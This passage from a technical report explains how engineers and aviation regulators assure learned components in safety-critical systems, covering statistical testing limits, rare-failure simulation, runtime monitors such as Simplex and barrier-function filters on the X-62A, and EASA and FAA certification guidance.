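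θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−bn))

If θ is 90% and b is one in a billion per hour, a million hours without a failure raise the engineers' confidence only from 90% to 90.01%. Reaching 95% takes about 750 million hours, which is a quarter of what the rule of three requires but still impractical. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, the same initial belief cuts the test from 30,000 demands to about 7,500, which could save a project months.

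The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini point out that good design practice is evidence that software may be free of faults, but not evidence for any particular failure rate. An argument that software is fault-free suits a short, simple program, but it is harder to argue that a neural network is free of dangerous faults when it makes some errors on its own test data. Developers could instead appeal to the record of similar networks, but they would need a way to measure similarity, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure even for ordinary software.

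### Simulation that looks for rare failures

Engineers can greatly reduce the number of trials they need by concentrating simulations on dangerous situations. Suppose one flight in 10,000 meets severe mountain waves, and the altitude-hold network fails on 1% of those flights and never on others. Its failure rate is one in a million flights, so engineers sampling ordinary flights would have to simulate about 100 million to see 100 failures. If they put severe waves in every simulated flight, they would see about 100 failures in 10,000 flights. They would then divide the measured failure rate by 10,000, because only one ordinary flight in 10,000 meets such waves.

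The general method is called importance sampling. Engineers draw each situation x with a probability q(x) that favours danger, and correct for its true probability p(x):

failure rate = average of (1 if x causes a failure, otherwise 0) × p(x)/q(x)

In another method, splitting, engineers run a batch of simulations, keep those that came closest to failure, and start many new runs from those points. They don't need to know in advance which situations are dangerous. If there are nine such stages and one run in ten passes each, the probability of failure is one in a billion. Engineers can roughly estimate that probability with 1,000 runs per stage, or 9,000 in total.

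These methods reduce the computing needed to estimate a tiny probability, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the simulator's. If severe waves are ten times as common as engineers assume, the real failure rate is ten times their estimate. Real failures may also have causes that the simulator leaves out, like the vision errors that crashed the Delft racing drone. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that fast emulators let software testers run far more cases, but testers then have to trust the test equipment and the program that decides whether each output is correct.

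The search can also miss failures. Splitting works best when a system approaches failure gradually, so that near misses lead the search to real failures. A network may instead change its output abruptly, as ACAS Xu did when an intruder passed directly behind the aircraft.

### New conditions and new versions

All these methods depend on how closely the tests match real use. If no situation is more than r times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in testing. Suppose mountain waves occurred on 1% of test flights but occur on 30% of flights on a new route, so r is 30. After 300,000 test flights without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one failure in 100,000 flights. On the new route, the limit rises to 30 in 100,000, and engineers would need 30 times as many test flights to restore the original figure. Conservative Bayesian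 inference requires the same increase.

The effect on conformal prediction can be worse. If a margin fails 5% of the time on the old route, the upper limit on its failure rate on the new one could be 30 times as high, or 150%, which guarantees nothing. If the new route has conditions that were absent from the test flights, r is infinite and the test results put no limit on the failure rate under any of these methods. Simulation is more adaptable because engineers can change the mix of weather and recalculate the failure rate, but only for conditions that the simulator includes.

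A new version of the model raises a different problem, because the tests were run on the old one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make ordinary software, so engineers need new evidence after every change. They can at least trace which functions in engineered code use the altered lines, although the Ariane failure shows that they can still overlook something. Retraining a network can change every weight, so a version that handles mountain waves better may do worse in calm air.

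Frequent updates leave little time to test each version. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers about 18 million miles a month. If the developers release a new version every month, even a month without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 16 per 100 million miles, which is 15 times the rate for human drivers. To count earlier miles, the developers would have to show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one in every situation that matters.

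Developers can repeat some tests quickly, but reusing the same examples weakens the guarantee. If they use the same 10,000 held-out examples to compare 100 versions that they fixed in advance, the generalisation bound widens from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. If they use the results to design the next version, the examples are no longer independent of the model and that bound doesn't apply. For conformal prediction, they need to measure the new version's errors and calculate a new margin. They can rerun a simulation overnight, but they also have to repeat the search for rare failures, because the new network may fail in different situations from the old one.

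## Can a model go unverified if its outputs are checked?

Engineers can sometimes verify a much smaller program that checks what a learned model does, instead of proving properties of the model itself or testing it for centuries. When a check fails, the system switches to a fallback. This works best when a program can check the whole output, as with a mathematical proof. It works less well when the check depends on sensors, or when the system has no safe fallback.

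### Sorting with an untrusted program

Lui Sha set out this approach in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and Sha (2008) illustrates it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, which is simple and slow, but can't verify a fast, complicated sorting program. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not add, delete or change any item. A checker then goes through the list once to check whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

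A steering or braking command is harder to check, because engineers usually can't define a single correct one. Sha's Simplex architecture instead checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe after the command. A monitor runs this check continuously. It leaves the learned controller in control as long as the backup could keep the system safe, and switches to the backup before that stops being true. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switching rule, but not the learned controller. Engineers call the general method runtime assurance.

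Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example in service, though its flight software has no learned parts. Its main controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses simpler control laws from the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in use for over 25 years. While the main controller is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

### Braking for an obstacle

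Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 50 metres away, and the backup is to brake at 6 m/s². From speed v, with deceleration a, the car stops in:

v²/(2a) = 400/12 = 33.3 metres

That leaves a margin of 16.7 metres. But the sensors, computer and brakes need time to respond. If the total delay τ is 0.3 seconds, the car travels another 6 metres before it starts to slow, so the backup can prevent a collision only while:

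distance ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

The right-hand side is now 39.3 metres. At a steady 20 m/s, the car gets that close in 0.53 seconds, so the monitor must order full braking by then.

But an unverified controller might not hold a steady speed. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates for 0.4 seconds, from one check until the brakes respond to the next. By then the car has travelled 8.2 metres and reached 21.2 m/s, and it needs another 37.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over at 45.7 metres, about a fifth of a second after the car passes the 50-metre point.

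The calculation uses the distance, the speed and a few constants. It doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so developers can retrain the controller every month without repeating the safety argument. The argument still relies on how well the brakes work. On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 4 m/s², it needs the full 50 metres to stop even without a delay, so the monitor should already have acted.

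### Control barrier functions

A switch from normal driving to full braking is abrupt. Engineers can intervene more gently with a control barrier function, a measure of the safety margin that some available command can always keep from falling below zero. For the car, ignoring the delay, it could be:

h = distance − v²/(2a)

The car is safe while h is at least zero. A program called a safety filter allows only commands that satisfy:

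dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. The constant α sets how late the filter steps in. For the car, the condition works out as a minimum level of braking:

braking ≥ a × (1 − αh/v)

With α = 1 per second, a car 50 metres from the obstacle has to brake at 1 m/s² or more. With a 5-metre margin at the same speed, the minimum would be 4.5 m/s², and with no margin it would be the full 6 m/s². If the learned controller brakes hard enough, the filter changes nothing; otherwise it substitutes the closest command that satisfies the condition.

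Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier function proves only that the system stays in a safe region, so the learned controller can do anything inside it.

### A standard for aircraft

ASTM International, a standards organisation, wrote requirements for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised them in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). The unverified component can be a neural network, a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, or a person. Designers surround it with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks sensor data for consistency before the monitor uses it.

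*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes two demanding requirements for relying on checks instead of verifying the model. First, the monitor and recovery functions need the assurance level that the learned component's job would require. If that job is safety-critical enough for level A, they need level A too. Second, designers must show that each condition in which the learned component will operate has both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must develop it or exclude that condition from the operational domain.

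One example in F3269 is automatic ground collision avoidance, in which software supervises a human pilot. The software predicts the aircraft's path and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system on fighter jets has saved 13 pilots in 12 incidents.

### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The US Air Force has used the same approach to fly learned controllers in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the aircraft's safety system, which dates from the 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

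In 2023, learned agents flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Verifying each version by conventional means would have been very slow, but the automatic safety trips stayed the same throughout. The safety pilots never had to use their own switch to disconnect an agent during the dogfights. This doesn't count automatic trips, so it doesn't show how often the agents approached a limit.

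Later tests extended the agents' role. In April 2026, agents using live infrared sensor data intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In July, DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control.

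The X-62A has also carried a barrier-function filter. An aircraft has no simple formula like v²/(2a), so Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. Their program repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's present state and takes the smallest margin along the way as h. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

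command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The pilot has full control when the aircraft is far from any limit and λ is close to 0, and the backup has full control at the limit, where λ is 1. In 14 tests in September 2024, pilots deliberately flew toward altitude limits and the edge of a permitted area, and the aircraft never crossed either. However, it exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way than the model assumes. The filter also intervened well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against a limit.

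In these flights, the filter supervised a human rather than a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related filter that supervised a neural-network controller, but only in simulation.

A simpler set of checks had more gaps. Learned agents first flew the XQ-58A, a large military drone, in July 2023. The drone's computer disconnected an agent that exceeded limits on speed or altitude, and clipped each command to a permitted range. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes a safety analysis before the flights that treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time. The analysis found that clipping could not prevent dangerous combinations of individually acceptable commands. It also could not stop growing oscillations, because the limiter ignored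 earlier commands. The remote pilot also had no direct indication of whether the agent was in control. The drone's design was already fixed, so the team compensated with test procedures.

### What overrides cost

Some learned controllers depend heavily on their checkers. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that its checker, a set of rules called the shield, intervened an average of 6.7 times per mission over 180 drone missions. One of those rules, the barrier rule, was active for about 13 seconds of each mission. The shield also helped the drone finish. On one mission, the learned controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts alone and 19 of 36 with the shield.

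*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) found that a filter cut drops by a real robot hand from 88 to 46 when the hand relied on a depth camera. The filter was itself a learned model, so nobody had a proof that it would prevent a drop.

Interventions can also cause failures. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes a supervisor that briefly took control of a drone to avoid other traffic. With an ordinary learned controller, the drone then failed to reach its destination in about 47% of missions that would otherwise have succeeded. Controllers designed to cope with interruptions reduced the failure rate to between 24% and 38%.

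Overriding a learned controller can create distribution shift. In tests on a real robot, *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) found that a barrier-function filter often pushed the robot into situations the controller's training had not covered, and the controller struggled to recover. The success rate was 37% higher with a filter that kept the robot on its planned path.

Engineers can change a controller's inputs instead of overriding its commands. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared the two methods on controllers that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is poor. Filtering the commands produced no measurable gain in safety. Giving the controller worst-case estimates of the drones' positions reduced near mid-air collisions by 90%, because it could then use its learned avoidance manoeuvres. But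 this method relies on the learned controller to respond well, so engineers lose the independence from the controller that made a checker attractive.

### Outputs that a program can check completely

For some software, checking the output leaves almost nothing to take on trust. AlphaDev, a reinforcement learning system from Google DeepMind, wrote short routines for sorting three to five numbers, which larger sorting programs use constantly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaDev's routine for three numbers has 17 instructions instead of 18 and its routine for five has 42 instead of 46. The C++ library of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, now includes routines that AlphaDev found, which made sorting up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000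 items.

These routines only compare numbers and move them, so their behaviour depends only on the order of the inputs. Counting ties, three numbers have 13 possible orders and five have 541, so a tester can cover all possible inputs by trying each order. The neural network that found the routines doesn't run when people use them.

A learned database index does run a model in use. An index finds the position of a key, such as a customer number, in a sorted list. Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, trained models to predict that position. All the keys are available in advance, so developers can run the model on every one and record its largest error. If that error is 127 positions, searching the 255 positions centred on the prediction will always find a stored key, in at most 8 comparisons. A binary search of a full list of 100 million keys can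 take 27. The system uses a B-tree, the conventional index, for any part of the list where the model's errors are too large. The learned indexes were up to 70% faster than optimised B-trees and used about a tenth of the memory. The recorded error applies only to the keys used to measure it, so developers have to update it when new keys shift the others along the list.

An algorithm can limit the damage from a bad prediction even when nobody can check the prediction until it is too late. Researchers judge these algorithms, known as algorithms with predictions, by two ratios of the algorithm's cost to the lowest cost possible with hindsight. Consistency is the highest ratio when the prediction is correct, and robustness is the highest ratio whatever the prediction.

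The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, without knowing how long the season will last. Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar (2018), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, give a rule with an adjustable level of distrust λ, between 0 and 1. If a model predicts at least 100 days of skiing, the skier buys on day 100λ, and otherwise on day 100/λ. The guarantees are:

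consistency = 1 + λ
robustness = 1 + 1/λ

With λ = 0.5, the skier pays at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost if the prediction is right and at most 3 times if it is wrong. With λ = 0.1, the limits are 1.1 and 11. A skier who ignores the prediction, rents for 99 days and then buys never pays more than twice the lowest cost, so using a prediction raises that limit more when it is wrong than it lowers it when it is right.

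Mathematical proofs can be checked without this compromise. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose small core program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or a neural network found the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original conjecture, but the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

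### Sensors and backups

The braking monitor needs the distance to the obstacle. If it gets that distance from the same learned vision system that the controller uses, and the system misses a pedestrian, the monitor calculates a large margin and does nothing. Checking commands therefore helps little when perception is the learned part.

Engineers can give the monitor a separate source of information. In the Perception Simplex design, a simple geometric program looks for solid objects in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Engineers can analyse when this program will detect an object of a given size. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) develops the idea by letting the learned and conventional perception systems work together. But a program that finds solid objects can't recognise the colour of a traffic light or predict that a child is about to step off the pavement,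 so the monitor can prevent only some kinds of accident.

The backup is another weak point. A car can usually brake to a stop, although stopping on a motorway can be dangerous. A four-legged robot in mid-stride can't simply stop, and neither can a tokamak's controller. The X-62A's last backup is a human pilot, and an unmanned aircraft doesn't have one. A backup may also be safe but nearly useless, like the strapdown calculation that guaranteed a phone's position only to within hundreds of metres after a minute.

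Even where a good backup exists, engineers may not know all the states from which it can recover the system. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that quick switching rules are only as reliable as the certificates they depend on, and that restrictive certificates make them overcautious. The monitor then switches to the backup unnecessarily, and the system loses some of the performance that justified using a learned model.

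### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks the model's inputs and switches to the backup when they look unlike the training data. In principle, this addresses distribution shift directly, even when nobody knows what a correct output would be. But such detectors miss cases that seem obvious to people.

A natural way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train a second model to estimate how probable each input is, and flag the improbable ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained such models on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to the photographs they had been trained on.

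Other designs do better on standard tests, but developers choose the unfamiliar inputs in those tests. A high detection rate on images of house numbers may not carry over to fog or a damaged camera. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably in every setting unless those inputs are restricted in some way.

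False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images and the camera takes ten images a second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the backup takes over, but the car keeps moving while the monitor waits. At 20 m/s, a half-second wait uses up 10 of the 16.7 metres of margin in the braking example.

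### When checking is cheaper than finding

Nothing is lost by using an unexplained model if a reliable check covers everything users need from its output, and if checking costs much less than finding the answer another way. Let m be the cost of running the model, c the cost of the check and F the cost of the conventional method. If a share p of the model's outputs pass, the average cost is m + c + (1 − p)F. This is lower than F when:

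m + c < pF

In Sha's example, bubble sort takes about 500 billion comparisons to sort a list of a million items. A fast program might take 20 million, and checking its output takes one million. Running bubble sort only when the check fails saves time even if the fast program succeeds just once in 20,000 attempts, and the sorted list is correct every time.

Few of the physical systems in earlier sections meet both conditions. Researchers can check a predicted protein structure with laboratory experiments, but these cost about as much as finding the structure without a model. Forecasters can check a weather forecast easily and reliably against observations, but only after people have acted on it. The braking monitor is fast and needs little computation, but it covers only one of the many requirements a driver has to meet.

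## How have aviation regulators dealt with learned components?

Aviation regulators have so far kept learned models out of functions whose failure could kill people, though they don't insist on a full explanation of a neural network. The FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), will consider a model for less critical work if its developers freeze it before it flies and supply new kinds of evidence about its data, training and behaviour. Neither regulator has finished specifying this evidence, and the industry standard that should settle the details is months late.

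### A learning F-15 and a list of concerns

In the mid-2000s, NASA put a neural network into the flight controls of a modified F-15. The network's weights changed during flight so that the controller could adapt to damage. To test it, engineers simulated one of the two horizontal tail surfaces locking in place, which makes the aircraft roll when the pilot tries only to pitch it up or down. NASA's John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the pitch response. But the aircraft also tended to oscillate in roll, as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforced each other.

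NASA could accept this risk because the F-15 carried a test pilot and a conventional control system that could take over. An airliner manufacturer would have had to show in advance what the network might learn to do, and no aviation standard described how to do so.

Work on such a standard began more than a decade later. SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee in 2019 with members from industry, regulators and universities, according to their slides (2025). In April 2021 the committee published its Statement of Concerns, the document that found traditional methods insufficient on their own. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee worried about gaps in training data, unintended behaviour that conventional tests would miss, and outputs that neither designers nor users could justify. It was also concerned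 about the conventional equipment around the model. For example, an ordinary autopilot that gets its distance from the runway from a learned camera system needs an estimate of how wrong that distance might be.

Meanwhile, EASA was studying a real product with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up developing camera systems to guide landings and spot other aircraft. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* describes their joint study as the source of the first proposed guidelines, under the name learning assurance. A second joint study, published by EASA, examined how a trained model runs on an aircraft's own computer. EASA later used the landing system as a worked example in its concept paper on what it expects to ask of developers.

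### What learning assurance asks for

EASA defines learning assurance as planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and it must generalise and resist disturbances well enough for its task. In a document quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on unseen data. Its stated aim was "opening the 'AI black box' as much as practicable".

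The table lists the main kinds of evidence, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, with illustrations from the altitude-hold network in the first section.

| Subject | Evidence EASA asks for | Example for the altitude-hold network |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Complete, accurate, correctly labelled data that represent the operational domain, in separate sets for training, validation and testing | The recordings include heavy aircraft, cold air and mountain waves |
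| Training | A documented path from the raw data to the final model | Records show which flights and settings produced the 2,901 weights and constants |
| Generalisation | A numerical limit on how much worse the model can be on new data | A limit, in feet, on the extra error outside the recorded flights |
| Robustness | Stable behaviour under noise, small input changes and abnormal conditions | A flickering airspeed reading doesn't make the climb command jump |
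| Explanation | Enough for engineers to debug and justify the model, and enough for pilots to judge its outputs | Engineers can investigate a bad climb, and pilots can see when the inputs look wrong |

Developers must also record data while the model is in service, so that they can monitor it and investigators can study an accident. Approval is still possible when nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic, but EASA expects additional safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

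### The W-shaped process

Aircraft developers usually draw their work as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole aircraft, through those for each system and program, to the code at the bottom. The right arm climbs back through tests of the code, the systems and the aircraft, each compared with the requirements at the same height. A learned model has no detailed requirements near the bottom of the left arm, so EASA added a second V for learning, which turns the diagram into a W. For the altitude-hold network, the work would run as follows:

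1. Engineers write the requirements for the network and define its operational domain.
2. They collect flight recordings, check them against written quality requirements and divide them into separate sets.
3. They train the network on the ground and choose a version.
4. They verify that version against the requirements, using recordings it has not seen. This is the peak in the middle of the W.
5. They convert the network into code for the aircraft's computer.
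6. They verify that the code behaves as the trained network did, then test the system and the aircraft in the usual way.

Converting a trained network to run on an aircraft has its own steps because developers train networks on powerful computers, with software unsuited to avionics. To fit the network on the aircraft's processor, they might shorten each weight from 32 bits to 8, which slightly changes its commands. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can't verify that the converted network matches the original by examining the software or the hardware separately. They have to test the model after integration, and if the processor later changes, they have to work out which evidence to produce again.

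EASA asks developers to qualify their training tools (prove them trustworthy) only if the safety argument relies on them. It prefers developers to rely on the tools as little as possible and verify the finished, frozen model instead.

### Empty boxes in the data

It is much harder to show that no important situation is missing from the data than to check that a recording has the right label. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the operational domain contains no safety gaps. One method it suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and count the data in each.

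The altitude-hold network has five inputs. If engineers divide the range of each into ten parts, they get 100,000 boxes, and a million readings would average ten per box. But most readings would fall into the boxes for ordinary cruise, and the boxes for unusual combinations would stay empty. Engineers would have to decide which empty boxes represent physically impossible combinations and which are gaps in the data.

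The input domain of a landing camera is much harder to cover. Its developers can't divide the range of every pixel, so they would describe the domain by conditions such as the sun's height, visibility, runway slope and angle of approach. Twenty conditions with ten ranges each make 10²⁰ combinations, far more than anyone could cover. The count also leaves out any condition that nobody thought to list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) criticizes the lack of further guidance for developers on how to define the domain.

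EASA also asks for numerical generalisation bounds, but those in the section on testing were far too loose for flight control. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives and turns to formal verification. Formal verification suits the small ACAS Xu networks, but not most of what a landing camera must recognise.

EASA managed MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a two-year study of these problems. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the participants as Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They looked for practical ways to demonstrate generalisation, data completeness and robustness. EASA's guidance had included all three before there was an agreed way to demonstrate them.

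### General rules or individual cases

EASA started with general rules. It published an AI roadmap in 2020 and followed it with concept papers that classify systems by how much a person is involved. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system makes decisions or acts under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention.

On 10 November 2025, EASA issued Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first proposed regulation on AI. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems across the economy. The notice contains general requirements for Levels 1 and 2. A second notice, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace, is to fit them into the existing rules for particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the comment period for the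 first notice had closed in March and that EASA's replies were still pending in September.

EASA's technical guidance has moved ahead of its regulations. On 3 June 2026, it released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. This version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 systems, including operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Because the guidance is still a proposal, a developer can't yet use it to get a learned flight controller approved.

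The FAA began looking at learned systems around 2021 and held meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours existing certification processes unless they are clearly inadequate. Under the roadmap, developers should start with non-critical functions and lower-risk aircraft, such as drones and experimental types, and expand as experience grows. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and build the system. When a project raises a new problem, the FAA and the applicant agree on a solution in an issue paper.

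The difference is smaller in practice. EASA also works case by case while its general rules are unfinished. It applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product.

The regulators disagree more about what counts as good evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft industry standard emphasises how developers build a model over how the finished model behaves. In meetings with industry, it described six properties for which it expects requirements and evidence:

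- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones in its data
- what it does inside and outside its operational domain
- how large its errors will be in use, on average
- how much statistical confidence its outputs deserve
- how much an output changes when an input changes slightly
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Such requirements can give engineers some of the knowledge about a network that they had about the altitude-hold formula. With k = 0.1, the formula changes its command by 0.1 feet per second for each foot of altitude error. A sensitivity requirement could limit the network's change in command to 0.2 feet per second for each foot. Engineers might then prove or test that the network stays within that limit without knowing what the weights mean.

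The FAA is right that a careful development process can still produce a bad model, but tests of the finished model can't rule out very rare failures. Evidence about the process and evidence from tests are therefore both needed, and EASA asks for a good deal of both in its own guidance.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The clearest example of the FAA's approach is a modest function called Recommended Cruise Level, developed by the American avionics maker Collins Aerospace. It suggests the best cruising altitude, which changes during a flight because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel and meets different winds at different heights. The conventional algorithm needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

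Collins and the FAA chose this function because its errors could do little harm. It only makes suggestions, and a pilot decides whether to follow them. A bad suggestion would normally waste fuel. The function therefore has assurance level D, the lowest level that still requires evidence.

Collins first sent the FAA a paper with three parts. One described the network's design, purpose and operating conditions. Another covered the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the tools and settings used in training. The last gave test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing regulations, and the FAA approved an issue paper that records the agreement and applies to several FAA equipment standards.

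Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, stress that the network had to meet the usual assurance requirements even though it was only a small part of a larger program. At level D, however, those requirements are light. The conventional software standard requires tests against a program's top-level requirements, but it does not require structural coverage or tests against detailed requirements. Collins could therefore meet the standard without solving the problems neural networks cause with those two activities. The conventional algorithm also gave engineers something to compare the network with, as the lookup table did for ACAS Xu.

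The project shows that a learned model can fit into existing procedures when the effects of its failure would be minor. The issue paper settles how Collins may demonstrate compliance, but it does not approve a product for sale. It also gives little guidance for level C, where developers do have to trace and test detailed requirements.

### Frozen, supervised and not too critical

Both regulators start with frozen models. A frozen network responds the same way on every aircraft and every flight, so its test results apply to the network in service. NASA's F-15 network would not qualify, because its weights could change with each flight. Developers can still retrain a model on the ground, but EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that they must introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change.

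EASA also decided at first to accept only models trained by supervised learning, where each training example includes the correct answer. Developers can then measure a model's errors directly, and inspectors can examine a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning provides neither correct answers nor a fixed dataset, so the limit would exclude the learned controllers that raced drones and held fusion plasmas. The 2025 notice also covers unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data.

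The third restriction concerns the consequences of failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying it will initially reject learned components at levels A and B. A component's level can't be lowered merely because it is part of a larger system. EASA cites the lack of operational experience and accepted assurance techniques.

The rule of three may explain why the line falls between B and C. It estimates how long developers would have to test a model without a failure to show, from testing alone and with 95% confidence, that it meets the guideline for its level. The last column assumes 1,000 simulators running continuously at normal speed.

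| Level | Guideline, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340 years |

Neither regulator justifies its limits with this calculation, which also assumes a realistic simulator. But at levels C and D, a feasible amount of testing could make up for much of what developers don't know about a model. At level B, they would have to repeat a test lasting years for each new version, and at level A the test would take too long to be feasible.

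The notice may have slightly changed the limit on criticality. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial guide for drone operators, lists systems that could fail catastrophically among the exclusions. That description fits level A but not level B, where the worst failure is hazardous. EASA told Halldale only that it would limit criticality at first. The guide also lists as excluded systems that learn in operation and AI verification tools whose results no person checks independently.

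These restrictions don't apply to military test programmes, so learned agents could fly the X-62A under runtime assurance. EASA is exploring runtime monitors as a means of compliance for civil aircraft too, along with formal verification and automatically generated tests.

### A late standard and an uncertain first approval

Manufacturers want one document that both regulators will accept, as they already have for conventional software. The joint committee is writing it, with the number ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The document adopts learning assurance and the W-shaped process. It treats the model, together with the code that prepares its inputs and outputs, as one unit that engineers can verify and then fit into the rest of the system.

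The first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE opened the draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when the committee expected to publish it in June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found it still unpublished on 2 October 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The companion report on use cases has slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, when the committee also plans to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

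The delay matters most to EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its new regulations. Without the standard, the regulations may set requirements before the industry has agreed on how developers should show they meet them.

Forecasts of the first approvals have also been optimistic. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA might certify runway-overrun warning systems first and traffic detection next, all within 12 months. Traffic detection was one of Daedalean's main products. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers had applied to EASA and the first formal approvals were due by the end of 2025.

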